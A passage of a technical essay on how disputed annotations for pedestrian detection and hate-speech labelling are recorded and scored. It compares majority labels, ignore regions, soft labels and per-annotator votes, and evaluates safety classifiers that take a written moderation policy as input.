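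A labelling team could measure the sources of disagreement more directly by changing one thing at a time. It could first ask annotators to recheck the figures they disagreed about, which should catch most slips, then show them the next few seconds of video, and finally give them a rule for the cases still in dispute. The number of disagreements that disappeared at each step would give a rough estimate of how much each source contributed. With hateful posts, the last step would be harder to interpret, because annotators may follow a new rule while still believing it is wrong.

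## How borderline cases are recorded in labels and scores

Clearer rules and better pictures settle only some disagreements between annotators. The labelling team still has to record something for a doubtful figure or a disputed post, and the choice affects both training and testing. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a formula that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. In testing, the model is scored on how often its predictions match the labels.

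Suppose three of five annotators label a dim shape beside a road as a pedestrian, and three of another five label a post as hateful. A team could record either 3–2 split in six ways.

| Record | In training | In the test score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Pushes the prediction towards certainty | The minority's answer counts as an error |
| No label | The shape becomes background; the post leaves the dataset | Detecting the shape is a false positive; the post doesn't count |
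| Ignore region | No effect, if the software skips the region | No effect, whatever the detector does |
| Middle class | The model learns a third answer | Depends on whether the tester counts the third answer as yes or no |
| Soft label | Pulls the prediction towards 0.6 | Usually needs a threshold to turn it into yes or no |
| Every vote | The model learns the split, or each annotator's habits | The tester can accept more than one answer |

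### Forcing a choice

Most classifiers learn with a loss called cross-entropy. If p is the predicted probability that a post is hateful, and the label y is 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful", the loss is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If three of five annotators call a post hateful, the majority vote sets its label to 1, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the model's predicted probability that the post is hateful. The loss is 0.51 when p is 0.6, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, so training pushes the prediction towards 1. A post that all five annotators called hateful would have the same label, and the same loss at the same prediction.

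In practice a model learns from many similar posts, which softens the effect. If 60% of all possible annotators would call each of these posts hateful, a random group of five will produce a "hateful" majority about 68% of the time, so the model does best by predicting 0.68. With 101 annotators per post, the figure rises to about 98%. Taking the majority of a larger group therefore makes the labels look more decisive, even though opinion is just as divided.

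Majority voting is much better at correcting accidental errors. If each annotator independently misreads one post in ten, a majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. Majority voting therefore suits prescriptive labelling, where most remaining disagreements should be mistakes.

### Leaving the case out

Waymo's rule, as Vats and colleagues reproduce it, is to leave unclear objects unlabelled, which keeps boxes off shadows and dustbins. But ordinary training treats unlabelled objects as background, so the detector in effect gets the label y = 0 for something that three of five people thought was a person.

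If a borderline figure is labeled as background but was a person, the detector learns to dismiss people who look like that, who will mostly be far away, in the dark or partly hidden. The test has the same bias, because a detector that finds the person gets a false positive and one that misses the person is not penalized.

Waymo's dataset marks up to 14 key points on a body, such as elbows and knees, and records whether each is visible or occluded. It records less about whether an unclear shape is a person at all. A similar attribute for "possible person" would let each user of the data decide how to treat such shapes.

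Annotators also miss people by accident. *Garbage in, Garbage out* (Scholz, 2024), a thesis on ambiguous pedestrian labels, used 6,000 images from the EuroCity Persons dataset that a labelling company had relabelled. When annotators then searched the images for people without a box, they found 4,942. A detector trained on the company's labels would have learned to treat those people as background. Scholz wanted labels with ordinary human errors, so a carefully checked dataset should have fewer missed people.

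A disputed post differs from a disputed figure in an image because a team can remove all of it, leaving nothing for the model to learn as a harmless example. The danger is that deletion removes the posts a platform most needs help with. A list of slurs will catch many of the obvious cases, but annotators disagree about sarcasm, reclaimed slurs and polite hostility.

Deleting disputed examples also inflates the test score. If a classifier is right on 95% of 900 clear posts and 60% of 100 disputed ones, its accuracy is 91.5% on the full set but 95% without the disputed posts. A platform that relies on the second figure will underestimate how often users appeal.

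### A detector trained without ambiguous people

*Ambiguous Annotations* tested whether removing doubtful pedestrians improves a detector. Its ambiguity score combines the votes for "yes", "no" and "can't tell":

ambiguity = 1 − (1 − n_? / n) × 2 |n_yes / (n_yes + n_no) − ½|

Here n is the total number of votes and n_? is the number of "can't tell" votes. A 3–2 split scores 0.8 and a 4–1 split scores 0.4. Three "yes" votes, one "no" and one "can't tell" score 0.6. The researchers removed every person who scored 0.65 or more from the training data, so of these three examples, only the person with the 3–2 split would be removed. The votes are again a model's estimates. Ambiguous cases make up about 8.6% of the training data and 7.3% of the validation data, which served as the test set, according to Scholz, who also worked on this study.

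They trained the same detector with and without the ambiguous people, for 50 passes through the data each time. The main measure was the log-average miss rate, which *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* calls the most common score for pedestrian detectors. To calculate it, testers adjust the detector's threshold to allow a certain number f of false positives per image, and record the share m(f) of pedestrians it misses. They repeat this at nine values of f between 0.01 and 1, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and average the results:

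LAMR = exp[(1/9) Σ ln m(f)]

When trained without the ambiguous people, the detector had a lower log-average miss rate (LAMR, where lower is better), except on people who were 40% to 80% hidden. Its precision, the share of its detections that were right, rose, while its recall, the share of pedestrians it found, fell slightly overall and most for hidden people. Inspection of the errors suggested that ambiguous training examples had been causing false detections.

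*Ambiguous Annotations* presents this as a way to get better detectors for less money. That may be true for some uses, but a driverless car with fewer false alarms isn't clearly safer if it misses more half-hidden people, such as a child stepping out from behind a van. The paper does warn that pruning can leave a dataset unrepresentative, because ambiguous people are often occluded. It recommends inspecting what a threshold would remove and collecting or generating more examples of anything that becomes too rare.

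The paper also doesn't specify whether the software treated the removed people as background or skipped them. If it treated them as background, some of the lost recall may come from training the detector to classify hidden people as background. Skipping them might keep the gain in precision while losing less recall. The experiment covers one detector and one dataset, and two of the four researchers worked for Quality Match, a company that checks label quality.

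Removing ambiguous people from the test data improved every measure for both detectors, although neither detector had changed. Such choices can affect which detector looks best. Scholz found that correcting errors in the evaluation changed the ranking of detectors on the dataset's public leaderboard.

EuroCity Persons' *Detection benchmark*, a leaderboard that is now closed, ranks detectors on a "reasonable" subset of people over 40 pixels tall and less than 40% hidden. The top daytime entry has a log-average miss rate of 0.042 on this subset and 0.216 on occluded people, about five times as high. A developer could therefore remove examples from the training data and rank higher with a detector that is worse at detecting the people the ranking leaves out.

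### Ignore regions

Driving datasets have long had labels for cases that don't count in scoring. KITTI marks "DontCare" regions, and Caltech has a "person?" label for figures that might be people. EuroCity Persons uses ignore regions where people are too small or too crowded for separate boxes. If a detection matches no labelled person but overlaps an ignore region by more than half, it doesn't count as a false positive.

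When nobody can tell whether a person is there, marking an ignore region is fairer than leaving the spot unlabeled, because the detector's score doesn't drop whether or not it reports a person. The ignore region helps in training only if the training software also skips it, as Zhang and colleagues' software did for crowds.

EuroCity Persons also ignores people whom annotators could clearly identify, including anyone sitting, lying down or behind glass. A detector can therefore miss someone who has fallen in the road without affecting its score. nuScenes has the same kind of gap because it leaves wheelchair users unscored. A tester could close this gap by reporting, separately from the main score, how many people the detector finds in ignore regions where annotators were sure a person was present.

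Cyclists are also ignored in tests of pedestrian detection. Scholz notes that whether to ignore them should depend on the application, because some systems need to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians. For a car that brakes for both, confusing them may hardly matter.

Marking a single post "ignore" has the same effect on training and scores as deleting it. But the mark leaves a record, so outsiders can count the ignored posts and read some of them.

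### A middle class

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team that label content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The "controversial" label is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. A platform can run the classifier in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

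The name suggests that people disagreed about this content, but the team found most of it by comparing models. It divided the training data into halves and trained two models on the first half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model was stricter than the other. Both then labelled the second half, and wherever they conflicted the label became "controversial". The team repeated this with the halves swapped, and afterwards used a larger model to correct errors in the labels. (The report contradicts itself on which mix of examples makes a model stricter, but the method only needs the two to differ.)

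"Controversial" therefore mostly means that the content is close to the boundary, where two versions of a model disagree. People will also disagree about some of this content, but some may just be badly written or unlike anything in the training data. A post that divides the public evenly will still get a firm label if both models agree on it.

The team compared a mid-sized version of the classifier with one trained on only two classes. These are F1 scores for spotting unsafe prompts on three public test sets, where 100 is perfect:

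| Test set | Two classes | Three classes, strict | Three classes, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

Loose mode does far better on the first two sets and far worse on the third, Aegis. The Qwen team attributes this to Aegis's labellers following a stricter policy. This is a good argument for an intermediate class, since no single boundary could match all three sets.

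Having both a strict and a loose mode also makes the headline results hard to compare. For each test set, the published averages use whichever mode scored higher. The largest Qwen3Guard model averages 90.0 on English prompts this way, ahead of the next best classifier, PolyGuard, at 87.0. But averaging the published scores for each mode separately gives 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both below PolyGuard. The lead on chatbot replies is more solid, because strict mode alone averages 83.6, compared with 79.9 for the next best classifier.

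Choosing a mode for each policy is legitimate, and a real platform would do it too, but it would have to choose before seeing the answers. It could perhaps label a few hundred of its own posts and test both modes on them.

A detector could also have an intermediate class. A car might slow down for a "possible person" and brake hard only for a definite one, and a platform could send controversial posts to a reviewer. Both systems have to act on these cases, so the class is most useful when there is an option between ignoring a case and responding fully.

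### Soft labels

A soft label records the 3–2 split as y = 0.6, and the cross-entropy becomes

L = −[0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)]

Its slope is −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.6. Any other prediction gives a higher loss, as a few values show:

| Prediction p | Loss with majority label (y = 1) | Loss with soft label (y = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
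| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, a prediction of 0.99 is nearly perfect. With the soft label it is much worse than a coin toss.

The usual tests don't measure how closely predictions match the annotators' vote shares. If the threshold is 0.5, predictions of 0.6 and 0.99 both count as "hateful", so replacing one with the other doesn't change the F1 score. A tester has to compare the predictions with the vote shares directly, for example by calculating the cross-entropy on the test set. Even a perfect prediction for a post that annotators split 3–2 on has a cross-entropy of 0.67 nats, so the tester should subtract this minimum before comparing datasets.

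A soft label based on five votes is a poor measure of opinion on a single post. If three of five randomly chosen annotators call a post hateful, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all annotators who would agree runs from about 15% to 95%. A model trained on many similar posts can average out some of this noise.

A score of 0.6 means different things in the two fields. When three of five annotators label a post hateful, 0.6 estimates the share of people who find it hateful. A dim shape in an image either is a person or isn't, and annotators looking at the same dark pixels can all make the same mistake, so three votes out of five don't amount to a 60% chance that it's a person. Engineers can check the score if they have later frames that show what such shapes turned out to be, but they can't check whether a post is hateful this way. If 80% of the shapes that got three votes out of five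 were people, 0.8 would be a better label.

Soft labels need several votes per item, and *Ambiguous Annotations* notes that most datasets don't provide them. Collecting them for every pedestrian would be expensive. Scholz's annotation project saved money by asking five annotators first and adding others, up to ten, only when the first five disagreed.

### Keeping every vote

A team that stores each annotator's vote can later calculate a majority label, a soft label or an ambiguity score, but it can't recover the votes if it stores only the majority label. Training on each vote as a separate example has the same effect as training on the soft label, because the average of the separate losses equals the soft-label loss.

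Keeping annotators' answers separate also lets researchers score a model against whichever annotator it matches best. SAM 3, a vision model from Meta, takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines everything in an image that matches it. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, accept that a phrase can have several valid readings. For the main part of their benchmark, they had three annotators independently outline the matching objects. They compare the model's outlines with each annotator's, calculate an F1 score for each comparison and keep the highest. Each score covers the whole image, so the model can't get credit for matching one annotator on the first object and another on the second.

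The final score multiplies two results:

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC

The first, pmF1, measures how well the outlines match on images that contain the object, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. IL_MCC is a correlation, from −1 to 1, between the model's output and the annotators' labels on whether the image contains the object. Outlines count only if the model assigns them more than 50% confidence.

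Carion and colleagues measured human performance by taking the two of three annotators who agreed best on each image and scoring one against the other. Humans got 72.8 and SAM 3 got 54.1. The human figure is an upper limit, since it always uses the best pair. On the images with three sets of outlines, the best pairs scored 76.2 and random pairs only 55.5, so trained annotators often gave quite different answers. In one example they disagreed about whether a vehicle was a Jeep. SAM 3's 54.1 is not directly comparable with the 55.5 for random pairs, because SAM 3 had three chances to match and its score covers a larger set of images.

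That larger set includes many phrases for things that aren't in the image. These make up 84% of the image–phrase pairs, and each has only one reference answer, so the best-match rule doesn't help when a model finds something the single annotator didn't.

Counting a detector's output as correct if it matches any annotator's answer is reasonable for photo search but too lenient for a car. If two annotators draw a box around a dim shape and the third doesn't, a detector that misses it can still be scored as correct. A safety test could instead count a miss whenever the detector fails to find a person that at least one annotator marked, but this would also penalise detectors for some annotators' mistakes.

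Best-match scoring works for outlines because most possible outlines match no annotator's. It doesn't work for a yes-or-no question about a post. When annotators split 3–2 on whether a post is hateful, either answer matches at least one of them, so every classifier is scored as correct. The disputed posts are then as useless for comparing classifiers as if the team had deleted them.

Votes are more useful for moderation when a model learns to predict each annotator's separately. One design processes the post once and then predicts every annotator's vote, and the loss counts only the annotators who voted on that post. A tester can compare each prediction with that person's actual vote, and a platform can see how many annotators would probably object to a new post, and which ones. Oesterling and colleagues' models of individual annotators serve a similar purpose.

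Such a model needs many votes from each annotator, and it will reproduce their mistakes along with their opinions. A platform also can't use it for someone who has never labelled anything, unless the platform assumes that person thinks like one of the annotators.

Another approach, which Scholz describes, estimates the true label and each annotator's error rates together. If one annotator tends to overlook small pedestrians, the method can give that person's "no" less weight. Scholz objects that it assumes every image has one true label, which fails when the image is ambiguous. The objection is more serious for hate speech, where the method could wrongly assign a high error rate to the only annotator who recognises a slur.

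A platform that has predicted how people would vote on a post must still decide whether to remove it. It could go with the majority of the predicted votes, which would bring back the forced choice, or give more weight to the votes of the people the post is about. Either way, the platform would have written down its weights, so outsiders could dispute them if it published them.

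## Models that read the class definition as text

An ordinary classifier learns its class from the labels alone, so developers have to relabel examples and retrain the model to change what counts as a pedestrian or as hate speech. Many newer models instead take the class definition as part of their input. A developer types "pedestrian" or pastes in a hate-speech policy, and the model applies that text to an image or a post without further training.

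When a model reads the class definition as text, the written rules can affect its verdict directly, instead of only through the annotators. But the model has already learned meanings for words like "pedestrian" and "hateful" from its training data, and it may apply those instead of the developer's definitions.

### Matching a phrase to part of an image

An open-vocabulary detector finds objects that match a word or phrase the user supplies at run time. Most build on vision-language models, which developers train on large collections of captioned images from the web. In a common design, one part of the model turns an image region into a list of numbers, and another part turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both parts so that an image and its caption get similar lists.

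To find pedestrians, the detector compares the list for each region, v, with the list for the word "pedestrian", w. SigLIP, an image-text model, turns the comparison into a probability:

p = σ(a v·w + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here v·w measures how similar the lists are, and a and b are numbers fixed in training. The probability of a match is 0.88 when a v·w + b is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2. Typing "stroller" instead of "pedestrian" changes only w.

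The numbers for a phrase therefore reflect how people use it in captions, which may not be how a carmaker uses it. Madan, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models*, found such mismatches in nuImages, a set of driving images with 18 classes. The detector's boxes fit ordinary English usage but not the nuImages rules. The rules treat a truck's cab and its trailer as separate objects, but the detector, when prompted with "truck", drew one box around the whole vehicle. The rules also put a cyclist inside the bicycle's box, but the detector left the cyclist out.

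Madan and colleagues tried several ways of conveying what the dataset's classes mean and measured the results in average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. Synonyms taken from the annotators' instructions, such as "cart" for a class called "pushable-pullable", raised the score of the detector Detic only from 14.40 to 14.92. MQ-GLIP, a detector that accepts words, example images or both, scored 17.01 with class names alone, 14.07 with ten example images per class, and 21.42 with both.

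These numbers are out of date. The winning team in a competition that closed in June 2024 reached 45.35 on the same task, but didn't publish its method. The experiment used only nouns as text, so it doesn't show that written rules fail. It does suggest why synonyms help so little. The detector already recognised trucks but lacked the rule about where a truck ends, and another word for "truck" doesn't supply that rule.

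The more recent SAM 3 also accepts only short noun phrases, which are enough for "pedestrian" but not for Waymo's two-metre rule.

### Following Waymo's full rules

Vats and colleagues built a system that takes the whole rulebook as input and uses existing models without retraining them. A language model first splits the rulebook into numbered rules. A small vision-language model then describes the image, and a search picks out the rules whose wording is closest to that description. Next, a model called the Worker (Gemini 2.5 Flash) draws boxes around pedestrians, and a segmentation model turns each box into an exact outline.

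A second role, the Supervisor, compares the outlines with the selected rules and lists missing people, false detections and outlines that need adjusting. SigLIP checks the Supervisor's proposed boxes, and the Worker makes the corrections. The cycle repeats until a small controller stops it. The controller adds up the remaining problems, counting each missed or false object as 1 and each adjustment as 0.1, and is trained to predict whether another round is worthwhile.

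Vats and colleagues compared this system with three others on their 101 Waymo images. The scores give the average overlap with the reference outlines, where 100 is a perfect match:

| System | One word | Condensed rules | Full rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-13B | 66.7 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| Grounded SAM | 75.0 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 alone | 67.8 | 71.4 | 69.0 |
| Worker and Supervisor | not reported | not reported | 80.6 |

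LISA and Grounded SAM work well with short prompts but did much worse when they were given the rules. Gemini could handle long text but improved little with it. Even with the full rulebook, it scored below Grounded SAM prompted with one word.

Overlap is a weak measure of rule-following, because many rules affect few pixels. An outline that omits a handbag breaks Waymo's rule on carried items but loses very little overlap. The new system's lead of almost 12 points over Gemini may therefore come largely from checking the image several times rather than from following the written rules. Running the same system with only the word "pedestrian" would help separate the two explanations.

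The design also has weak points that more rounds may not fix. If the first description of a mannequin is "a woman", the search may not return the rule that excludes mannequins. The two-metre rule for large objects requires the model to judge real size from a photograph. If the model overestimates an umbrella's length, it will apply that rule and leave out an object that the rules explicitly include.

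### Giving a safety classifier its policy

OpenAI trained its older moderation models on thousands of labelled examples and never gave them the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two alternative models that anyone can download and run with their own policy. Both are policy-conditioned classifiers, meaning safety classifiers that receive the labelling policy as text with each input, like the one Liu and colleagues built at Meta.

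The model returns a verdict with its reasoning. Suppose a gaming forum supplies a policy that bans sharing cheats but allows complaints about cheaters. For a post that links to a program that lets players see through walls, the model might return "violation", the rule number and a one-sentence explanation. If the forum later decides to allow cheats in single-player games, it can edit the policy and run the model again.

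This process still uses labels. OpenAI first developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The model learned from the experts' labels how to apply policies in general, so the experts' habits of interpretation may carry over to policies they never saw.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which the model receives several policies at once. The model classifies a piece of content correctly only if its verdict is right under every policy.

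| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the safety training | 32.1% |

A score below 50% may be better than it looks. If a model judges each of k policies correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability aᵏ. A result of 46.3% would then mean about 77% accuracy per policy with three policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the table is more useful for comparing models than for judging their reliability. The models are also a year old.

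The safety training added about 14 points for the larger model on this test, but only about 2.5 points of F1 on two public test sets. One possible reason is that the internal test is closer to the training data. Another is that general-purpose models already handle a single familiar policy well but have more trouble keeping several apart.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent up to 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning. For domains such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to select content for the slower model to examine. A platform that copies this arrangement still needs labels for the small classifiers, and its written policy has no effect on posts they don't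 pass on.

### Smaller and faster alternatives

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name with 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 120 billion in the larger OpenAI model. GLiGuard doesn't write out any reasoning. Its input is a list of label names, each preceded by a marker, followed by the text to judge. It processes the names and the text together, then scores all the labels at once, each from the model's internal state at that label's marker.

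GLiGuard takes 26 milliseconds on short texts, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard takes 426. Its average F1 for harmful prompts is 87.7, a point below Qwen3Guard's. But developers can choose only from its supported labels, which include 14 harm categories, and Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests of other label sets to future work. Like a detector that accepts class names, GLiGuard can take "hate speech" as input, but the input has no obvious place for a platform's exception for reclaimed slurs. The model also too readily flags harmless uses of alarming words, and it scores 74.3 on chatbot replies from XSTest, compared with WildGuard's 94.7.

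*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) keeps the full policy and shortens the reasoning instead. Its model, Latent Policy Guardrail, has 4 billion parameters and reads a numbered list of rules. The model takes ten internal steps before its verdict, four to work out what the user wants and six to compare it with the rules. Each step passes on a list of numbers instead of a written word. The model is trained so that these steps reproduce the internal state that a slower model reaches after writing out its reasoning. It then outputs a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

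LPG takes about 0.75 seconds per item on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for a similar-sized model that writes out its reasoning. Its average accuracy on two test sets is 84.5%, against 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B, a larger classifier for user-written policies. Nearly all of the lead comes from GuardSet-X, where LPG scores 96.9% and DynaGuard 81.7%. LPG was trained on that dataset's training examples, apparently unlike DynaGuard. On the other test set, which resembles data that both models trained on, LPG scores 72.2% and DynaGuard 71.8%.

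Nobody can read LPG's ten internal steps, so a reviewer sees only the rule number. Written reasoning gives the reviewer more to check, but OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it received. Written reasoning also doesn't always improve the verdict. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes another compact model that accepts free-text policies, and reports an average F1 of 0.85 on custom policies both with and without written reasoning.

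### Removing and reordering the rules

A model can score well without following the policy it is given. Most policies ban roughly the same things, so a model could flag whatever seemed harmful in its training data, without using the policy text, and still be right most of the time. To detect this, a tester has to change the policy while keeping the content the same.

For a set of violations, Li and colleagues removed only the rule that each one broke and measured how often the model's verdict correctly changed to "safe". Suppose a bank's policy forbids its chatbot to recommend shares, and a reply recommends one. If the bank deletes that rule, the reply becomes acceptable under the remaining rules.

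Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, gave the correct new verdict in 64% of cases, and a version that writes its reasoning did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three designed for user-written policies, did so in 36%. The 64% may overstate Qwen3-4B's ability, because its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9%. It probably labeled many violations safe under that policy, so it may have had few verdicts to change.

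When Li and colleagues removed the entire policy, all three models labeled nearly everything safe, so DynaGuard did respond to having a policy. It seems that the presence of a list of rules made DynaGuard stricter, but that its output depended too little on which rules the list contained.

Shuffling the rules shouldn't affect a verdict unless the policy gives the order some meaning, but it lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B kept almost the same accuracy, though about one in ten of its verdicts still changed with the order.

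### The same image under different policies

PolicyShiftBench, from *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), applies this kind of test to images on a larger scale. It pairs 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 test cases. Each of its seven risk categories, which include nudity, violence and privacy, has several policies for different settings. A medical site's policy might allow exposed bodies in an educational picture, while a family site's policy blocks them everywhere. All but three of the images are acceptable under some of their policies and forbidden under others.

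Song and colleagues separate what an image shows from whether it is allowed. Three vision-language models answer factual questions about each image, such as whether it contains a real weapon or a medical setting, and the majority answer is used. Ordinary code then applies each policy to those facts. Every test case includes one policy from each of the seven categories, and the image is unsafe if any of those policies forbids it.

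The main measure is the Policy Shift Score. It takes pairs of cases with the same image and risk category but opposite correct verdicts, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy and always gives an image the same verdict scores 0, while tossing a coin would score about 25. These are averages over policies like those used to train Song and colleagues' own model and policies held back from it:

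| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but it almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. F1 doesn't reflect this failure because blocking more tends to raise the score. If half the cases are violations, a program that blocks every image gets an F1 of about 67 and a Policy Shift Score of 0. People who took the test got an F1 of 90.1, so most of the cases are answerable. Newer models may have come closer to that score.

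A model can score low because it misclassifies what is in the image, even if it applies the policy text correctly. For example, a model that doesn't detect that a picture comes from a medical textbook will give the wrong verdict under the medical policy. Song and colleagues found the task harder for categories that depend on small details, such as private information and text inside images. Supplying the facts in words instead would show how many errors come from interpreting the images and how many from applying the policies.

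PolicyShiftGuard, their own model, learned from matched pairs. Each pair has one image, a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it. If s is the model's score for blocking the image, the extra loss is

L_pair = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)])

The loss is zero only when the score under the blocking policy exceeds the other score by at least a margin m. The image is identical in both cases, so the model can reduce this loss only by using the policy. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 dropped from 76.9 to 59.2.

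Even then, the model's F1 fell from 86.8 on the kinds of policy it was trained on to 67.0 on kinds held out of training, though it followed policy text better than its rivals. The pairs reverse HateCheck's method, which keeps the definition fixed and varies the post. A safety team could use both to test whether a classifier responds to small changes in the content and in the rules.

### Instructions and examples on Bluesky

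PolicyShiftBench uses constructed policies for images. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on text posts, often with pictures, from the social network Bluesky. They compared written instructions with past decisions as ways of conveying the platform's standards.

Their benchmark contains 4,000 posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.81, which is high for harm labels, though none of the three was a professional moderator.

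The basic written instructions were 242 words of label names and descriptions. The researchers could add 1,574 words on the principles behind the policy and 1,198 words of detail on what each label covers and exempts. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the details came from Hive, the company whose software applies some of the labels. For the other method, models received ten past decisions per label and ten safe posts.

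| System | F1 with full instructions | F1 with typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

These results are for the random posts, where Bluesky's system scored 0.22. Only 2.7% of those posts, or about 27, were unsafe, so each one has a large effect on the scores. Gemini found roughly 18 of them and Bluesky's system about three, which is a real difference. The differences between instructions and examples are too small to show that either works better.

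Examples that include pictures made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and multiplied the bill for GPT-5.6 by 32. The researchers also judged only 84% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled harmful to be unsafe, so a model that learns from these past decisions may learn their mistakes too.

Models did best when the examples were typical cases of each label. They did much worse when the examples were the past decisions most similar to the post under review, which led them to flag too many posts. A likely reason is that those similar posts all came from content Bluesky had labelled as harmful. The examples for a rude-sounding but acceptable post would therefore be the rude posts closest to it, with no similar acceptable post for contrast.

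The study also gives evidence on whether supplied text can override what a model learned earlier. Llama Guard 4 is a safety classifier that Meta trained on its own list of harm categories. With that list, it scored 0.14 on the random posts and flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, none of which was harmful. Bluesky's policy raised the score to 0.24 and cut those false alarms to about 4%. But Llama 4, the general-purpose model Meta built it from, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Together with DynaGuard's result, this suggests that safety training can make a model worse at following someone else's definition.

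Training on varied policies doesn't guarantee success either. Shieldstral, a classifier designed to accept different policies, found 96% of the harmful posts in a random sample, but it flagged a third of all the posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct. A platform with a small review team could make little use of those flags.

### What makes a definition usable

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (words or word fragments), which is roughly 300 to 450 English words. The model can handle about 10,000 tokens, but OpenAI's early tests suggest that very long policies confuse it and very short ones leave out necessary detail. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's public policy.

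The Bluesky results suggest that longer policies work better, since models did better with about 3,000 words than with 242. Details on scope and exemptions improved every model and brought flagging closer to the human rate, while the principles behind the policy helped less consistently. In the Waymo test, Gemini also scored slightly higher with condensed rules than with the full ones. A team can therefore cut explanations before rules. For a policy with many categories, OpenAI suggests compressing each category to 300–600 tokens. It also reports that judging several policies at once slightly lowers accuracy, so running the categories separately may be worth the extra cost.

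Examples can convey what is hard to put into words, as they did for MQ-GLIP. OpenAI advises including four to six short examples near the boundary, some that violate the policy and some that don't. Other evidence favours clear, typical examples. Typical past decisions worked best on Bluesky, and when Madan and colleagues retrained a detector on five images per class, choosing the most effective images instead of random ones raised its score for strollers from 13.1 to 18.5. The best images showed large, unobstructed strollers. Typical examples are probably more useful for teaching a model what nuImages means by "debris", and boundary examples for teaching a model that already recognises insults which ones the platform tolerates.

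Exceptions belong in the text because a model will otherwise tend to flag anything that resembles the core definition. OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a human reviewer. This is sound advice for a rule such as "news reports that quote a slur are allowed". It is harder to follow when the policy writers haven't agreed on the exception, and deleting "usually" would then make the rule look more settled than it is.

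A policy with exceptions also needs an order of priority. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 often disagreed about whether a Bluesky post was rude or acceptable. When Majumdar and colleagues asked the models which rules supported their verdicts, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exemptions. These citations may not reveal what produced the verdicts, but the policy allowed both readings. Two of the researchers reviewed disagreements between these models and agreed only weakly on which verdict was better (kappa = 0.27).

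Waymo's rules can conflict in the same way. If a shop worker carries a child-sized mannequin across the street, one rule would include the mannequin in the worker's label as a small carried object, and another would exclude it because it is a mannequin. An annotator could ask a supervisor which rule applies. A model will return an outline whichever rule it applies, so the developer may not notice the conflict unless the rulebook specifies which rule takes precedence and the developer tests the model on such an image.

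## Checking labels when no independent oracle exists

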